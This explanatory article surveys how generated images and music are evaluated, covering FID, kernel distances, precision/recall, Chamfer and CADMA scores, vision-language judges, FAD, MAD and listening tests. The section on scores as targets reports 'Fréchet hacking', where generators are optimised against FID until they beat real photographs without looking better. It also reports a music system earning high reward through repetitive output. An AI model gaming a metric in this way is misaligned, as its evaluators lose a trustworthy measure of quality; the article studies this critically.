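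The raters never saw a reference set of real images, so the result shows how many variants a model produces, not how well it covers the real data. Even unrealistic variants, such as blue apples, would raise the count. If one model made 90% of its apples red and another produced all colours equally often, either could be closer to the real data, depending on the collection they had learned from.

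## Can automatic scores stand in for human judgement of images?

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so researchers who want to check a model many times during training rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones, so they can in principle detect missing variety as well as poor quality.

### Comparing two clouds of points

Comparing images pixel by pixel does not work. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that shifting a picture by one pixel can change its pixel values a great deal, although it looks the same. Evaluators instead use a network trained for another task to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that they treat as the coordinates of a point. The real images form one cloud of points and the generated images another, and a formula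 measures how much the clouds differ.

The best-known score of this kind is FID, which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It takes its embedding from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. FID summarises each cloud by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

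FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

This is the squared Fréchet distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. In one dimension it reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. For Gaussians with means 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations 1 and 0.8, the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

The score depends only on the mean and covariance of each cloud. If half the generated points are at −1 and half at +1, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so they score a perfect 0 against the first Gaussian. But that Gaussian is densest around 0, where there are no generated points. Changing the embedding does not remove this weakness, because the formula stays the same.

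FID also depends on the number of images. *The Fault in Our Metrics* compared random selections of real ImageNet training images with the full training set. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000, although the images were equally good. FID scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images.

The kernel distance, or maximum mean discrepancy, can detect differences that the mean and covariance miss. It uses a kernel k, a function that is large when two points are close together. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, give the squared distance as

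E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. If the distributions are the same, points are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the terms cancel. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the points at −1 and +1 get a squared distance of about 0.04 from the Gaussian, instead of 0.

The result depends on the kernel. The usual version for images, the Kernel Inception Distance, uses a cubic polynomial, which compares only averages of products of up to three coordinates. It would also give the example a score of 0, because both distributions are symmetric.

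### Separating fidelity from diversity

FID and the kernel distance each give a single number, which cannot show whether a model's images are unrealistic or too similar to one another. Precision and recall, as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues defined them in 2019, measure these two problems separately. The evaluator draws a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside any of these balls. Recall is the share of real points that fall inside balls drawn the same way around the generated points.

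A single outlier can distort these scores. Suppose the real points are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 1. The ball around 10 extends to its nearest neighbour at 3, so it covers everything from 3 to 17. A model that generates only points near 15 gets perfect precision.

Naeem and colleagues replaced precision with density, the average number of real balls that contain a generated point, divided by k. In the example, a generated point at 1.5 lies in two balls and a generated point at 15 lies in one, so points in crowded regions count for more. They replaced recall with coverage, the share of real points whose own ball contains at least one generated point. Coverage needs no balls around generated points, which often include outliers whose balls would be very large.

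These two scores also have known expected values for a perfect model. The expected density is 1. If the real and generated sets are large and equal in size, each of a real point's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The point counts as uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which has a chance of about 1 in 2^k, so with k = 5 the expected coverage is about 97%. Precision and recall have no such formula, because their expected values depend on the shape of the data.

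### The 2023 test against human viewers

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest human evaluation of generative models. They collected 41 models, of which 13 were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on the FFHQ faces and 8 on photographs of bedrooms. The models included GANs, diffusion models, variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, and each produced 100,000 images.

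Stein and colleagues collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants in a real-or-fake test much like the untimed one of Zhou and colleagues. They then compared the human error rate for each model with its scores on 17 automatic metrics.

Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, and on faces they did about as well as GANs, but FID often gave GANs the better score. None of the common metrics computed with the Inception embedding correlated strongly with the human error rate, except on CIFAR-10.

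With only 8 to 13 models per dataset, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to 0.7 to be statistically significant, so failing to find one on a single dataset would prove little. The consistent bias against diffusion models is stronger evidence.

Stein and colleagues traced much of the problem to the embedding. They made heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception, these were mostly things other than the face in portraits, and a single object in bedrooms. This makes sense because Inception was trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, which don't include faces or bedrooms. But much of the picture had little effect even on ImageNet, the dataset Inception was trained on.

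They then recomputed the metrics with eight other networks and recommended DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied collection of images without labels. Its heatmaps covered the main objects and the overall structure of the picture. With this embedding, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgements and no longer favoured GANs. The formula mattered less than the embedding, since the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked the models almost identically when they used the same one.

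The disagreement between FID and people would not be a fault in FID if diffusion models produced realistic but repetitive images, because FID takes diversity into account and a real-or-fake test does not. Stein and colleagues checked for this on ImageNet by computing the Vendi score, which measures the variety within a set, separately for each class. GigaGAN was further from the diversity of real images than most of the diffusion models were, yet had a better FID.

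Participants were no more likely to misjudge real images that were rare. This is evidence against another possibility, that people mistake unusual images for fakes and so penalise the more varied models.

Changing the embedding did not fix every metric. Even with networks whose Fréchet distance agreed well with human judgement, high precision did not consistently accompany a high human error rate. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 also gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity. A diffusion model set to produce more realistic but less varied images still scored very well.

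### Testing the metrics on artificial data

Human judgements can provide a reference for realism but not for diversity. In *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) instead used artificial data for which they could work out how a metric should behave. They tested six pairs of metrics, including precision and recall, density and coverage, and a pair by Alaa and colleagues.

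Each test isolates one possible fault. In one, the generated data are a Gaussian that moves gradually away from the real one. In others, the generated data lose clusters or gain a single outlier. A program checks whether the metric moves in the right direction and whether it comes close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Some tests also check whether the metric stabilises once there are 1,000 real examples, and whether it stays the same under irrelevant changes such as a change of units.

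All the metrics failed many tests. Density did best, meeting 18 of the 30 criteria, while no diversity metric met more than 13.

All of them failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when the real and generated data matched in many others. Suppose each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the generated points differ from the real ones only by a shift of 6 in the first coordinate. With only that coordinate, the average squared distance is 2 between two real points and 38 between a real and a generated point, so the sets are easy to tell apart. With 1,000 coordinates, the averages are 2,000 and 2,036. Squared distances vary from pair to pair by about 90, which hides the difference of 36.

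Another test places real and generated points on the surfaces of two spheres with the same centre but different radii. The sets never overlap, so every score should be low. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost always about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so if the real points lie on that sphere, the ball around each one has about that radius. Generated points on a sphere of radius 0.9 are about √(1 + 0.81) ≈ 1.35 from every real point, so they fall inside all the balls and get perfect precision.

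If the generated sphere instead has a radius of 1.1, the distance is 1.49 and precision is zero. Recall is wrong in the opposite direction, at zero for the smaller sphere and 100% for the larger. The error in density can be even larger. With 1,000 real points and k = 5, each point on the smaller sphere lies in all 1,000 balls, which gives a density of 200, where a perfect model would score 1. Räisä and colleagues observed densities of around 200 in high dimensions.

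They answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are too simple to be informative. They reply that simple data make the right answer clear, and that a metric that fails on them is unlikely to work on more complicated data. The second is that some of the tests are irrelevant or badly designed, but every metric failed so many that it would still have failed many if a few were removed. The third is that an imperfect metric can be useful. They agree, but say its users need to know when it fails.

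The reply about simple data is only partly convincing for images. A metric that misses one shifted coordinate in 1,000 might still work well if the embedding represents every visible fault in many coordinates. The tests show how the formulas can fail, but not how often they fail on images.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* found a similar failure with real photographs. It added noise to the compressed versions of 5,000 images and then decoded them. The damage was visible, but precision and recall both stayed at 1.00. This test was unusually easy to pass, though, because the reference set contained every undamaged original, and each damaged image remained within its original's ball.

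### Two replacements from November 2026

The same paper proposes the Chamfer distance, which uses distances directly instead of checking whether points fall inside balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. In the noise test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as the damage increased.

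Increasing a "generated" set of real photographs from 10,000 to 50,000 images improved Chamfer-Coverage from 10.57 to 9.56, while recall stayed at about 0.5. Chamfer-Fidelity also separates models with similar FIDs. StyleGAN-XL has an FID of 2.09 and a Chamfer-Fidelity of 76.2, while the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 1.92 and a Chamfer-Fidelity of 58.0.

The paper does not compare its rankings with human judgements, so a difference in Chamfer distance is not yet evidence that people would see a difference. It also does not establish which embedding is best. Exact copies of real images would have a Chamfer-Fidelity of zero, the best possible score.

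The Chamfer distance also detects wrong class proportions poorly. In one experiment, 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes made up 90% of the images instead of 10%. FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, but Chamfer-Coverage rose only from 10.09 to 11.14.

It also doesn't solve the problem of the two spheres. Points on the smaller sphere are 1.35 from the nearest real point, whereas new points from the correct sphere would be 1.41 away. Both Chamfer scores would therefore rate the wrong sphere above real data, for much the same reason that k-means scored higher than real digits in the Parzen window estimates.

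*CADMA* (2026) focuses on whether generated images match the proportions of the real ones. Ordinary coverage lets a single generated image cover any number of real images. CADMA uses similar balls around the real images but limits their size, and it pairs each generated image with at most one real image whose ball contains it. A standard algorithm finds the largest number of pairs, and the score is the share of real images that have a partner.

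Suppose there are five real images of cats and five of dogs, and a model generates nine cats and one dog. Assume each real image's ball contains all the generated images of the same kind of animal. Ordinary coverage is 100%, because every real image has a generated one nearby. CADMA can pair only five cats and one dog, so its score is 60%. The other four real dogs are covered but have no partner, so the score for mode dropping is 40%. The four surplus generated cats give a score of 40% for mode collapse.

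The main test used real CIFAR-10 images as both the real and the generated set, then gradually replaced images from nine classes with images from the tenth. The correct score falls linearly from 1 to 0.1. Over this and three similar tests, two of them with artificial data, CADMA's average error was 0.027. Clipped Coverage had the next lowest error, 0.035, and ordinary coverage and recall had errors of about 0.21.

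CADMA's lead over Clipped Coverage is small, and its neighbourhood size of k = 70 came from an experiment on CIFAR-10, which is also the source of two of the four tests. The mode-dropping score can also mislead. It rises as a kind of image becomes rarer but falls again when that kind disappears, because its real images are then no longer covered at all. CADMA measures only diversity, so an evaluator needs another score for fidelity.

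### What happens when a score becomes the target

Researchers have long chosen among models by FID, but training a model to minimise it was impractical because a reliable FID takes tens of thousands of images, while a training step typically uses about a thousand or fewer. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the mean and covariance over many steps and using only the newest images to adjust the generator. Their best FID on ImageNet was 0.72, lower than the 1.68 scored by real photographs from the validation set.

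Yang and colleagues show that the generated images are not better than real ones, although they score better by this measure. They compute the Fréchet distance with six embeddings, divide each distance by that of the validation photographs so that real images score 1, and average the six ratios. The table shows the results for pMF-B, a small model that generates an image in one step. None of these versions used the CLIP embedding in training, so the last column is an independent check.

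| Embeddings used as the training target | FID | Average ratio, six embeddings | Ratio with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | **0.81** | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | **4.20** | **9.81** |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on the Inception embedding reduced FID by three-quarters but barely changed the CLIP ratio. Training on SigLIP, a newer network that learned from images and text, more than doubled FID, although Yang and colleagues found that the objects in the pictures were better structured.

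Seventeen people also compared grids of nine images, casting 2,929 votes. They preferred the models trained on three embeddings to the original versions, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately pushed the Inception-based scores to an extreme. These include the Inception Score, which is high when the Inception network classifies each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. At 100 times the usual learning rate, the model reached an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09. But its pictures had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and its average ratio rose to 50.66.

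Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD* and give a simpler example. Without changing the generator, they searched for one fixed noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern was clearly visible and made the images worse, but it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. The same thing can happen during ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run, the Fréchet distance measured with Inception fell by 29.4%, while the distance measured with CLIP rose by 8.5%.

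Optimising FID does not always do harm. *The Fault in Our Metrics* evaluated two larger models that Yang and colleagues had trained using Inception features alone. The Fréchet distance with DINOv2 improved from 111 to 68 for pMF-H, which was already a one-step generator. It worsened from 80 to 124 for JiT-H, which the training also converted from a multi-step generator to a one-step generator. Both models had an FID of 0.39, so the difference did not show in that score.

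Gao and colleagues' remedy is to add an embedding that changes during training. One step adjusts the embedding to push real and generated images apart, and the next adjusts the generator to bring them together, much as in a GAN. Doubling all the embedding's numbers would quadruple the distance without separating the images any better, so the method rescales them to keep the spread of the real images constant. The method reduced Fréchet ratios, averaged over several embeddings, some of which were not used in training, by 32% to 41%.

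Fréchet and kernel distances can also limit the loss of diversity caused by optimising other scores. When developers train a generator to maximise a reward, such as a score for following the prompt, its images often become more alike. Passaro and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's distribution of images. At the same reward, diversity was up to 29% higher than with the usual penalty.

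### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so an evaluator can ask it which of two pictures is better. This method does not need a set of real images for comparison. How well the model's answers match people's judgements depends heavily on the question it is asked.

Automatic scores agree best with human judgement when the question is narrow. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), a study of how word order in a prompt affects an image's layout, compared four models' labels with expert labels on 2,400 outputs. Agreement was measured by kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a kappa of 0.81, and the worst had 0.47.

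*ImagenWorld* (2026) asked for ratings of broader qualities. The model's ratings correlated with people's about as closely as people's ratings correlated with each other, from 0.57 for content coherence to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt. The model did worse on visual defects and gave overly high scores to images with unreadable text or glitches at the edges of objects. This is a serious weakness in a test of realism, because such defects often reveal that an image was generated.

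Preferences are harder to predict. In *GenArena* (2026), the best of several Qwen3-VL models matched people's choice of image in 68.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. *TASTE* (2026) used graphic designs and compared models with the majority choice of five professional designers. The vision-language models matched that choice only 51% to 54% of the time. A preference model trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images reached 54.3%.

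Some of the errors come from the order in which the judge sees the images. When *TASTE* counted only the verdicts that stayed the same after the two designs swapped places, agreement rose to between 55% and 66%. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked models to pick the best of several images for each of 300 prompts about particular cultures. A model with 4 billion parameters picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of the prompts when the order changed. Human ratings of its picks were barely higher than those of random picks.

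For this small model, keeping only the choices that stayed the same when the options were reordered removed many bad decisions. A model with 8 billion parameters had almost no order bias, and filtering its choices in the same way mostly discarded good decisions. A safeguard that improves one judge's results may therefore make another's worse. Many of these studies used small open-weight models, so their results may understate what the strongest current models can do.

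Using several models as judges does not necessarily help, because they can share the same faults. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and three vision-language models which of two images showed stronger evidence of a particular value, or whether they were about the same. The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.55) more than people did (0.30). But the best single model had a kappa of 0.30 with the human majority, and the majority vote of the three models had 0.15. Most of the disagreement was about ties. The human majority called the two images about the same in 30 of 60 pairs, and the model majority did so in 5.

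## How is generated music judged?

A viewer can compare two pictures in a few seconds, but comparing two three-minute songs takes six minutes. Using short excerpts saves time but leaves out much of what makes a song good, such as a theme that returns or an ending that the earlier parts build up to. Ten seconds of a song can sound fine even if the whole song has no clear structure.

A melody also has no single correct continuation, so an evaluator cannot score a generated continuation by its distance from the composer's. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, add that music depends on a balance between expectation and surprise, and that the right balance varies with context. Noise is not always a fault, because a musician may want a distorted sound.

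Listeners also differ in taste and training. Someone without musical training may not hear how a Bach chorale differs from other classical music, and so cannot judge how well a model imitates one.

### Notes and sound

Some models generate symbolic music, a list of notes and instructions for playing them, while others generate the sound itself as audio. A symbolic piece has no sound until a person or a synthesiser plays it, and Lerch and colleagues warn that inexperienced listeners may confuse the quality of the music with the quality of its rendering.

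Symbolic formats also differ in what they record. MIDI stores the pitch, timing and force of each note as played, while MusicXML stores the written score, including separate parts, dynamics and articulation marks. MIDI cannot distinguish F sharp from G flat, which are the same key on a piano but have different roles in a score. *Does Notation Matter?* (Poltronieri, Spanio and colleagues, 2026) used about 13,000 scores, 61% of which had at least one note whose spelling could not be recovered from its pitch.

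Most automatic scores for symbolic music compare simple statistics of generated and human-written pieces, such as how often each pitch occurs. Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, point out that histogram overlap, a common score, ignores the order of events. For example, a melody played backwards has the same pitch histogram as the original.

### What likelihood captures in music

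Many music models are autoregressive, so they can compute the exact probability of a sequence of notes. A high likelihood on held-out scores shows that a model has learned which notes tend to follow which, including common rhythms and harmonies, but it does not measure how the music sounds.

Average loss per token cannot be compared between formats. If one format uses four tokens per note and another uses two, a model that loses 8 nats per note scores 2 nats per token in the first and 4 in the second. Summing the loss over a whole piece removes this difference, but a richer format still contains more information to predict. Poltronieri and colleagues compared formats in other ways, including a paired listening test in which a MusicXML model ranked highest.

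Audio models such as MusicGen, an open text-to-music system, predict tokens from a codec, a network that compresses sound. Their likelihood therefore depends on timbre and recording noise as well as the notes. *When Noise Lowers the Loss* (2026) found that adding noise to music often lowers the loss. In the examples published with the paper, two seconds of noise begin five seconds into the music. The loss jumps when the noise starts but then drops and stays low, so the damaged recording can end up with a lower average loss than the original.

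*Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) compared MusicGen's loss with human ratings from five datasets. Predictions based on average loss correlated with the ratings at only −0.30 to 0.24, while a small network given the loss over time reached 0.55 to 0.95. In the dataset with the 0.95 correlation, each clip's target was mostly the rating given to the system that made it, so the network may have scored well just by recognising the system.

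The type of surprise also mattered. On one dataset, ratings were lower for clips in which MusicGen's predictions were more often confident but wrong, and higher for clips in which they were often uncertain and wrong. An unexpected note is not necessarily a mistake when many continuations are plausible.

The small version of MusicGen can process only 30 seconds of audio at a time, so Li and colleagues had to cut whole songs into 30-second pieces. The likelihood the model assigns to a song therefore cannot reflect a theme's return after two minutes.

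### Three kinds of listening test

In a mean opinion score test, listeners rate each clip, usually from 1 to 5, and the evaluator averages the ratings. MusicEval, a collection of 2,748 clips from 31 text-to-music systems, has five expert ratings per clip. If a clip's ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average of five has a standard error of 0.45, so a difference between averages of 3.2 and 3.6 could easily be due to chance. The average for a whole system has a much smaller error because it covers about 88 clips.

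Engineers who test audio compression include a hidden reference, an unlabelled copy of the original recording, among the sounds that listeners rate. In the MUSHRA format, listeners hear the original and rate several versions against it. One is the hidden reference, and another is the anchor, a deliberately damaged version, such as a copy without its high frequencies, that gives everyone the same example of poor quality. For very small defects, engineers use a stricter format, BS.1116, in which listeners rate only two sounds against the original, and one of them is the hidden reference.

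These formats suit compression and restoration, where there is an original to compare against. Freely generated music has no original, so *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) recommends paired comparisons. The evaluator can turn the results into Bradley–Terry ratings, as image leaderboards do.

Some researchers instead ask listeners whether a person or a machine made the music. Lerch and colleagues object that this rewards imitation over creativity. If a model learned from students' compositions, listeners might be unable to tell its pieces from the students' because both sound amateurish. Lerch and colleagues also criticise studies that treat a failure to find a difference as proof that there is none, since a small test can easily miss one.

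The table shows who judged the music in five public collections, and how much of it they heard.

| Collection | Listeners | Task | Length heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicEval | About 5 experts per clip | Rating | Up to about 30 seconds |
| SongEval | 4 professional annotators per song | Rating | Whole songs, 3.5 minutes on average |
| MusicPrefs | Paid online workers | Paired comparison | About 10 seconds |
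| AIME | More than 2,500 online participants aged 18 to 34 | Paired comparison | 10 seconds |
| Music Arena | Visitors to a public website | Paired comparison | About 36 seconds on average |

Only the SongEval annotators could judge the form of a whole song. Listeners can hear noise, an ugly timbre or an unsteady beat in ten seconds, but preferences based on such short clips are little evidence of how well the music is structured over several minutes.

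### How inconsistently researchers run these tests

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics*, Silveira, Morais and colleagues (2026) examined the questions that researchers ask listeners. Among 648 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ISMIR, a leading conference on music and computing, they found 150 about generating music. Most did not give the exact wording of their questions, and only five had a working link to the original questionnaire. Many listed just a word such as "creativity" or "naturalness", so readers have to guess what listeners thought they were rating.

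Silveira and colleagues extracted 284 questions, used a language model to put them into a standard form, and checked the results by hand. They then converted each question into an embedding and removed near-duplicates, which left 57. An algorithm sorted these into six groups, which a music professor named. They propose the groups as the basis for a common questionnaire and identify the most representative question in each.

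| Dimension | Most representative question |
|---|---|
| Rhythm | Does the drummer keep a steady tempo? |
| Melody | What is the overall quality of the melody? |
| Audio | How good is the audio quality? |
| Composition | Do you like this composition? |
| Structure | How good is the long-term structure? |
| Lyrics | Do the lyrics give a similar impression to the input text? |

The groups were stable when the analysis was repeated on resampled data, but they are based only on the wording of the questions, which no listener answered. Listeners may be unable to separate melody from composition in a piece, or may separate qualities that the groups combine. Harmony, a basic part of music, has no group of its own. Some of the chosen questions are also poorly suited to general use, because the one for rhythm assumes that the piece has drums and the one for composition measures liking.

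Even with a common questionnaire, researchers would still have to decide how to run the test. Modrzejewski and colleagues list nine things that researchers should report, including how they chose the clips, who the listeners were and how much musical training they had. Listeners should hear clips from the different systems in random order, without the systems' names, and all clips should go through the same loudness adjustment. Several people should judge each clip, and each person should judge several clips, so that the analysis can distinguish low scores due to a harsh listener from those due to a bad clip.

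### What FAD computes

The Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD, applies the formula behind FID to embeddings of real and generated audio clips. It was designed in 2019 to evaluate programs that clean up damaged music. The original version computes the embeddings with VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds.

The formula can measure only differences that the embedding preserves. A sound classifier may represent a piano playing wrong notes in much the same way as one playing the right notes, because the instrument is the same.

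*Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (Biswas and Villemoes, 2025) measured how much the choice of embedding matters. It used a MUSHRA test in which 66 listeners had rated 24 excerpts of speech and music after heavy compression, and calculated FAD between each compressed excerpt and its original. With the same recordings and formula, the strength of the correlation with the listeners' scores ranged from 0.38 with EnCodec, a compression network, to 0.85 with a version of CLAP, a network trained to match music with text. This task was easier than judging free generation because every excerpt had an original to compare it with.

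FAD also depends on the collection of real music used as the reference. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) warn against the commonly used MusicCaps collection because it includes poor recordings, so a system can improve its FAD by sounding worse. A FAD value therefore means little unless it is reported with the embedding, the reference collection and the number of clips.

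### Where 0.14 and 0.62 come from

Papers on music evaluation, including *MuQ-Eval*, cite agreement with listeners of 0.14 for FAD with VGGish and 0.62 for a newer metric, the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD). Both figures come from one experiment by Huang and colleagues, who ranked seven open text-to-music systems.

The MusicPrefs dataset contains 2,520 paired comparisons of music clips, 120 for each pair of systems. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the clip with the better sound quality and, separately, the more musical one, and could declare a tie on either question. They did not see the text prompts, so how well a clip matched its prompt could not affect their answers.

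The figures are values of Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of systems, one checks whether the metric and the listeners put them in the same order. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for random ones.

| System | Rank by listeners | Rank by FAD (VGGish) | Rank by MAD |
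|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen Large | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| MusicGen Medium | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| MusicGen Small | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| MusicLDM | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Riffusion | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The seven systems form 21 pairs. FAD ranks 12 of them in the same order as the listeners and 9 in the opposite order, so τ = 3/21 = 0.14. All nine mismatches come from ranking the three MusicGen models below MusicLDM, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM 2. MAD matches the listeners' order on 17 pairs and reverses it on 4, so τ = 13/21 = 0.62. All four mismatches involve Stable Audio Open.

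MAD differs from FAD in both the embedding and the formula. It uses MERT, a network trained on music recordings without human labels. It sorts the real and generated clips into clusters and compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster. If one cluster holds 30% of the real clips but 5% of the generated ones, the score gets worse, even if the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

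Huang and colleagues chose this combination using artificial tests. They added noise to recordings, put wrong notes and timings into MIDI files, restricted a generator's access to its earlier output, and reduced the variety of its prompts. Each kind of damage had 11 levels, which a good metric should rank in order of severity. MAD's average τ was 0.84, compared with 0.49 for FAD with VGGish. VGGish embeddings were especially poor at detecting wrong notes.

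With only seven systems, 0.62 is an imprecise estimate. A random ranking would match or beat MAD about 3.5% of the time and FAD 39% of the time. The paper calls MAD's result statistically significant, but the two-sided p-value it reports is 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The listeners' ranking is uncertain too. MusicLDM and Stable Audio Open have Bradley–Terry strengths of 12.2 and 11.4, so listeners would choose MusicLDM over Stable Audio Open only about 52% of the time. Swapping these two in the listeners' ranking would raise MAD's τ to 0.71 and lower FAD's to 0.05.

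Individual workers also disagreed often. For 126 pairs, two more people voted, and at least two of the three agreed on musicality in 88% of cases and on sound quality in 76%. Three people choosing at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would produce such a majority 78% of the time. Averaging many votes can still reveal differences between systems, but a single vote on sound quality in this dataset is weak evidence about a clip.

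### Twelve systems and five embeddings

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, which produced the AIME dataset. Twelve text-to-music systems generated music from the same 500 prompts, each made of three tags for features such as genre, instrument and mood. For 100 of the prompts, listeners compared each system's music with every other system's and with real recordings that had the same tags. They made 7,800 comparisons of which music they preferred and another 7,800 of how well it matched the tags.

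All clips were instrumental and ten seconds long. When a system produced longer pieces, the researchers used the ten seconds with the most energy, to avoid silence. The preference questions alone required about 43 hours of listening, and would have required 780 hours with three-minute songs.

Listeners preferred three commercial systems, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, to the real recordings. As with images, preference therefore does not measure how closely a model imitates its data.

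The researchers then calculated FAD with five embeddings. The table shows how many pairs of systems each version of FAD put in the wrong order, leaving out two systems that listeners rated equally.

| Embedding used for FAD | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 65 | τ |
|---|---|---|
| CLAP trained on music and general audio | 9 | 0.72 |
| CLAP trained on general audio | 14 | 0.57 |
| PANN (sound classifier) | 18 | 0.45 |
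| VGGish (sound classifier) | 23 | 0.29 |
| EnCodec (compression) | 23 | 0.29 |

All five versions ranked Riffusion too low, and four put it last, although listeners had put it seventh. The version with PANN ranked the three best systems in the correct order, but put the listeners' least favourite system fourth.

FAD with a CLAP embedding did well here, but in the experiment by Huang and colleagues its τ was only 0.14, the same as with VGGish. One reason may be the wider range of quality, which made the three commercial systems easy to separate from most of the others. Another may be that the two groups of listeners disagreed. Those in the larger study clearly preferred Riffusion to AudioLDM 2, whereas the MusicPrefs workers slightly preferred AudioLDM 2. The choice of clips and listeners can therefore cause part of a metric's apparent error.

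### Predicting the rating of a single clip

FAD and MAD score whole collections of clips, so they cannot pick the better of two clips. In *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) trained a predictor that rates individual clips. It passes ten seconds of audio through MuQ, a network already trained to represent music, which they left unchanged. A small added network learns from the expert ratings in MusicEval which moments to weight most heavily and how to convert the result into a predicted rating.

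On clips not used in training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.84 for single clips and 0.96 for the average ratings of the 31 systems. The second figure is higher because averaging partly cancels out the errors on individual clips. More elaborate training methods made almost no difference.

The test clips came from the same 31 systems as the training clips, so these figures do not show how well the predictor would work on clips from a new system. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test it on other datasets. A predictor's accuracy can vary widely between datasets. Li and colleagues found that the enjoyment score from an older predictor, Meta's Audiobox Aesthetics, had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings in MusicEval but only 0.04 with those derived from MusicPrefs.

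For the same reason, the claim that *MuQ-Eval* is 4.8 times better than Audiobox is misleading. The figure comes from dividing MuQ-Eval's correlation of 0.96, for system averages on MusicEval, by the correlation of 0.20 that another paper obtained for Audiobox on different data.

Zhu and colleagues also damaged 114 highly rated clips and checked how often the predicted rating fell. Chance would give 50%.

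| Damage | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 97% | 52% |
| Added noise | 99% | 39% |
| Changed pitch | 51% | 43% |
| Changed tempo | 58% | 46% |

The predictor reliably detects bad sound, but adding a little noise raised its rating more often than not. The paper treats the results for pitch and tempo as a weakness, but they are hard to interpret because a song moved to another key or played slightly faster isn't necessarily worse. Wrong notes, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues, would show more clearly whether the predictor detects musical mistakes.

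### What a listener's rating still adds

A learned predictor reproduces the opinions and rating habits of the people who rated its training clips. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that predictors trained on SongEval use genre as a shortcut for quality and overrate pop music. Only new ratings can reveal such an error, or show whether the predictor's scores still match people's ratings when a new kind of system appears.

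Independent ratings matter even more when developers train a generator to raise a predictor's score, because the score, like FID, can then improve without the output improving. In one case, systems that play along with a live musician learned to earn a high reward with repetitive output.

Ratings also reflect individual taste, which averaging removes. *MuQ-Eval* suggests that 150 rated clips would be enough to build a personal predictor, since a version trained on that many reached a rank correlation of 0.76. But those ratings were averages over several experts, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn one person's taste.

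Listeners can also judge a piece's overall form if they hear all of it, although most of the large listening tests have not included this task. According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, no accepted metric distinguishes a coherent three-minute piece from one that sounds plausible at each moment but drifts.

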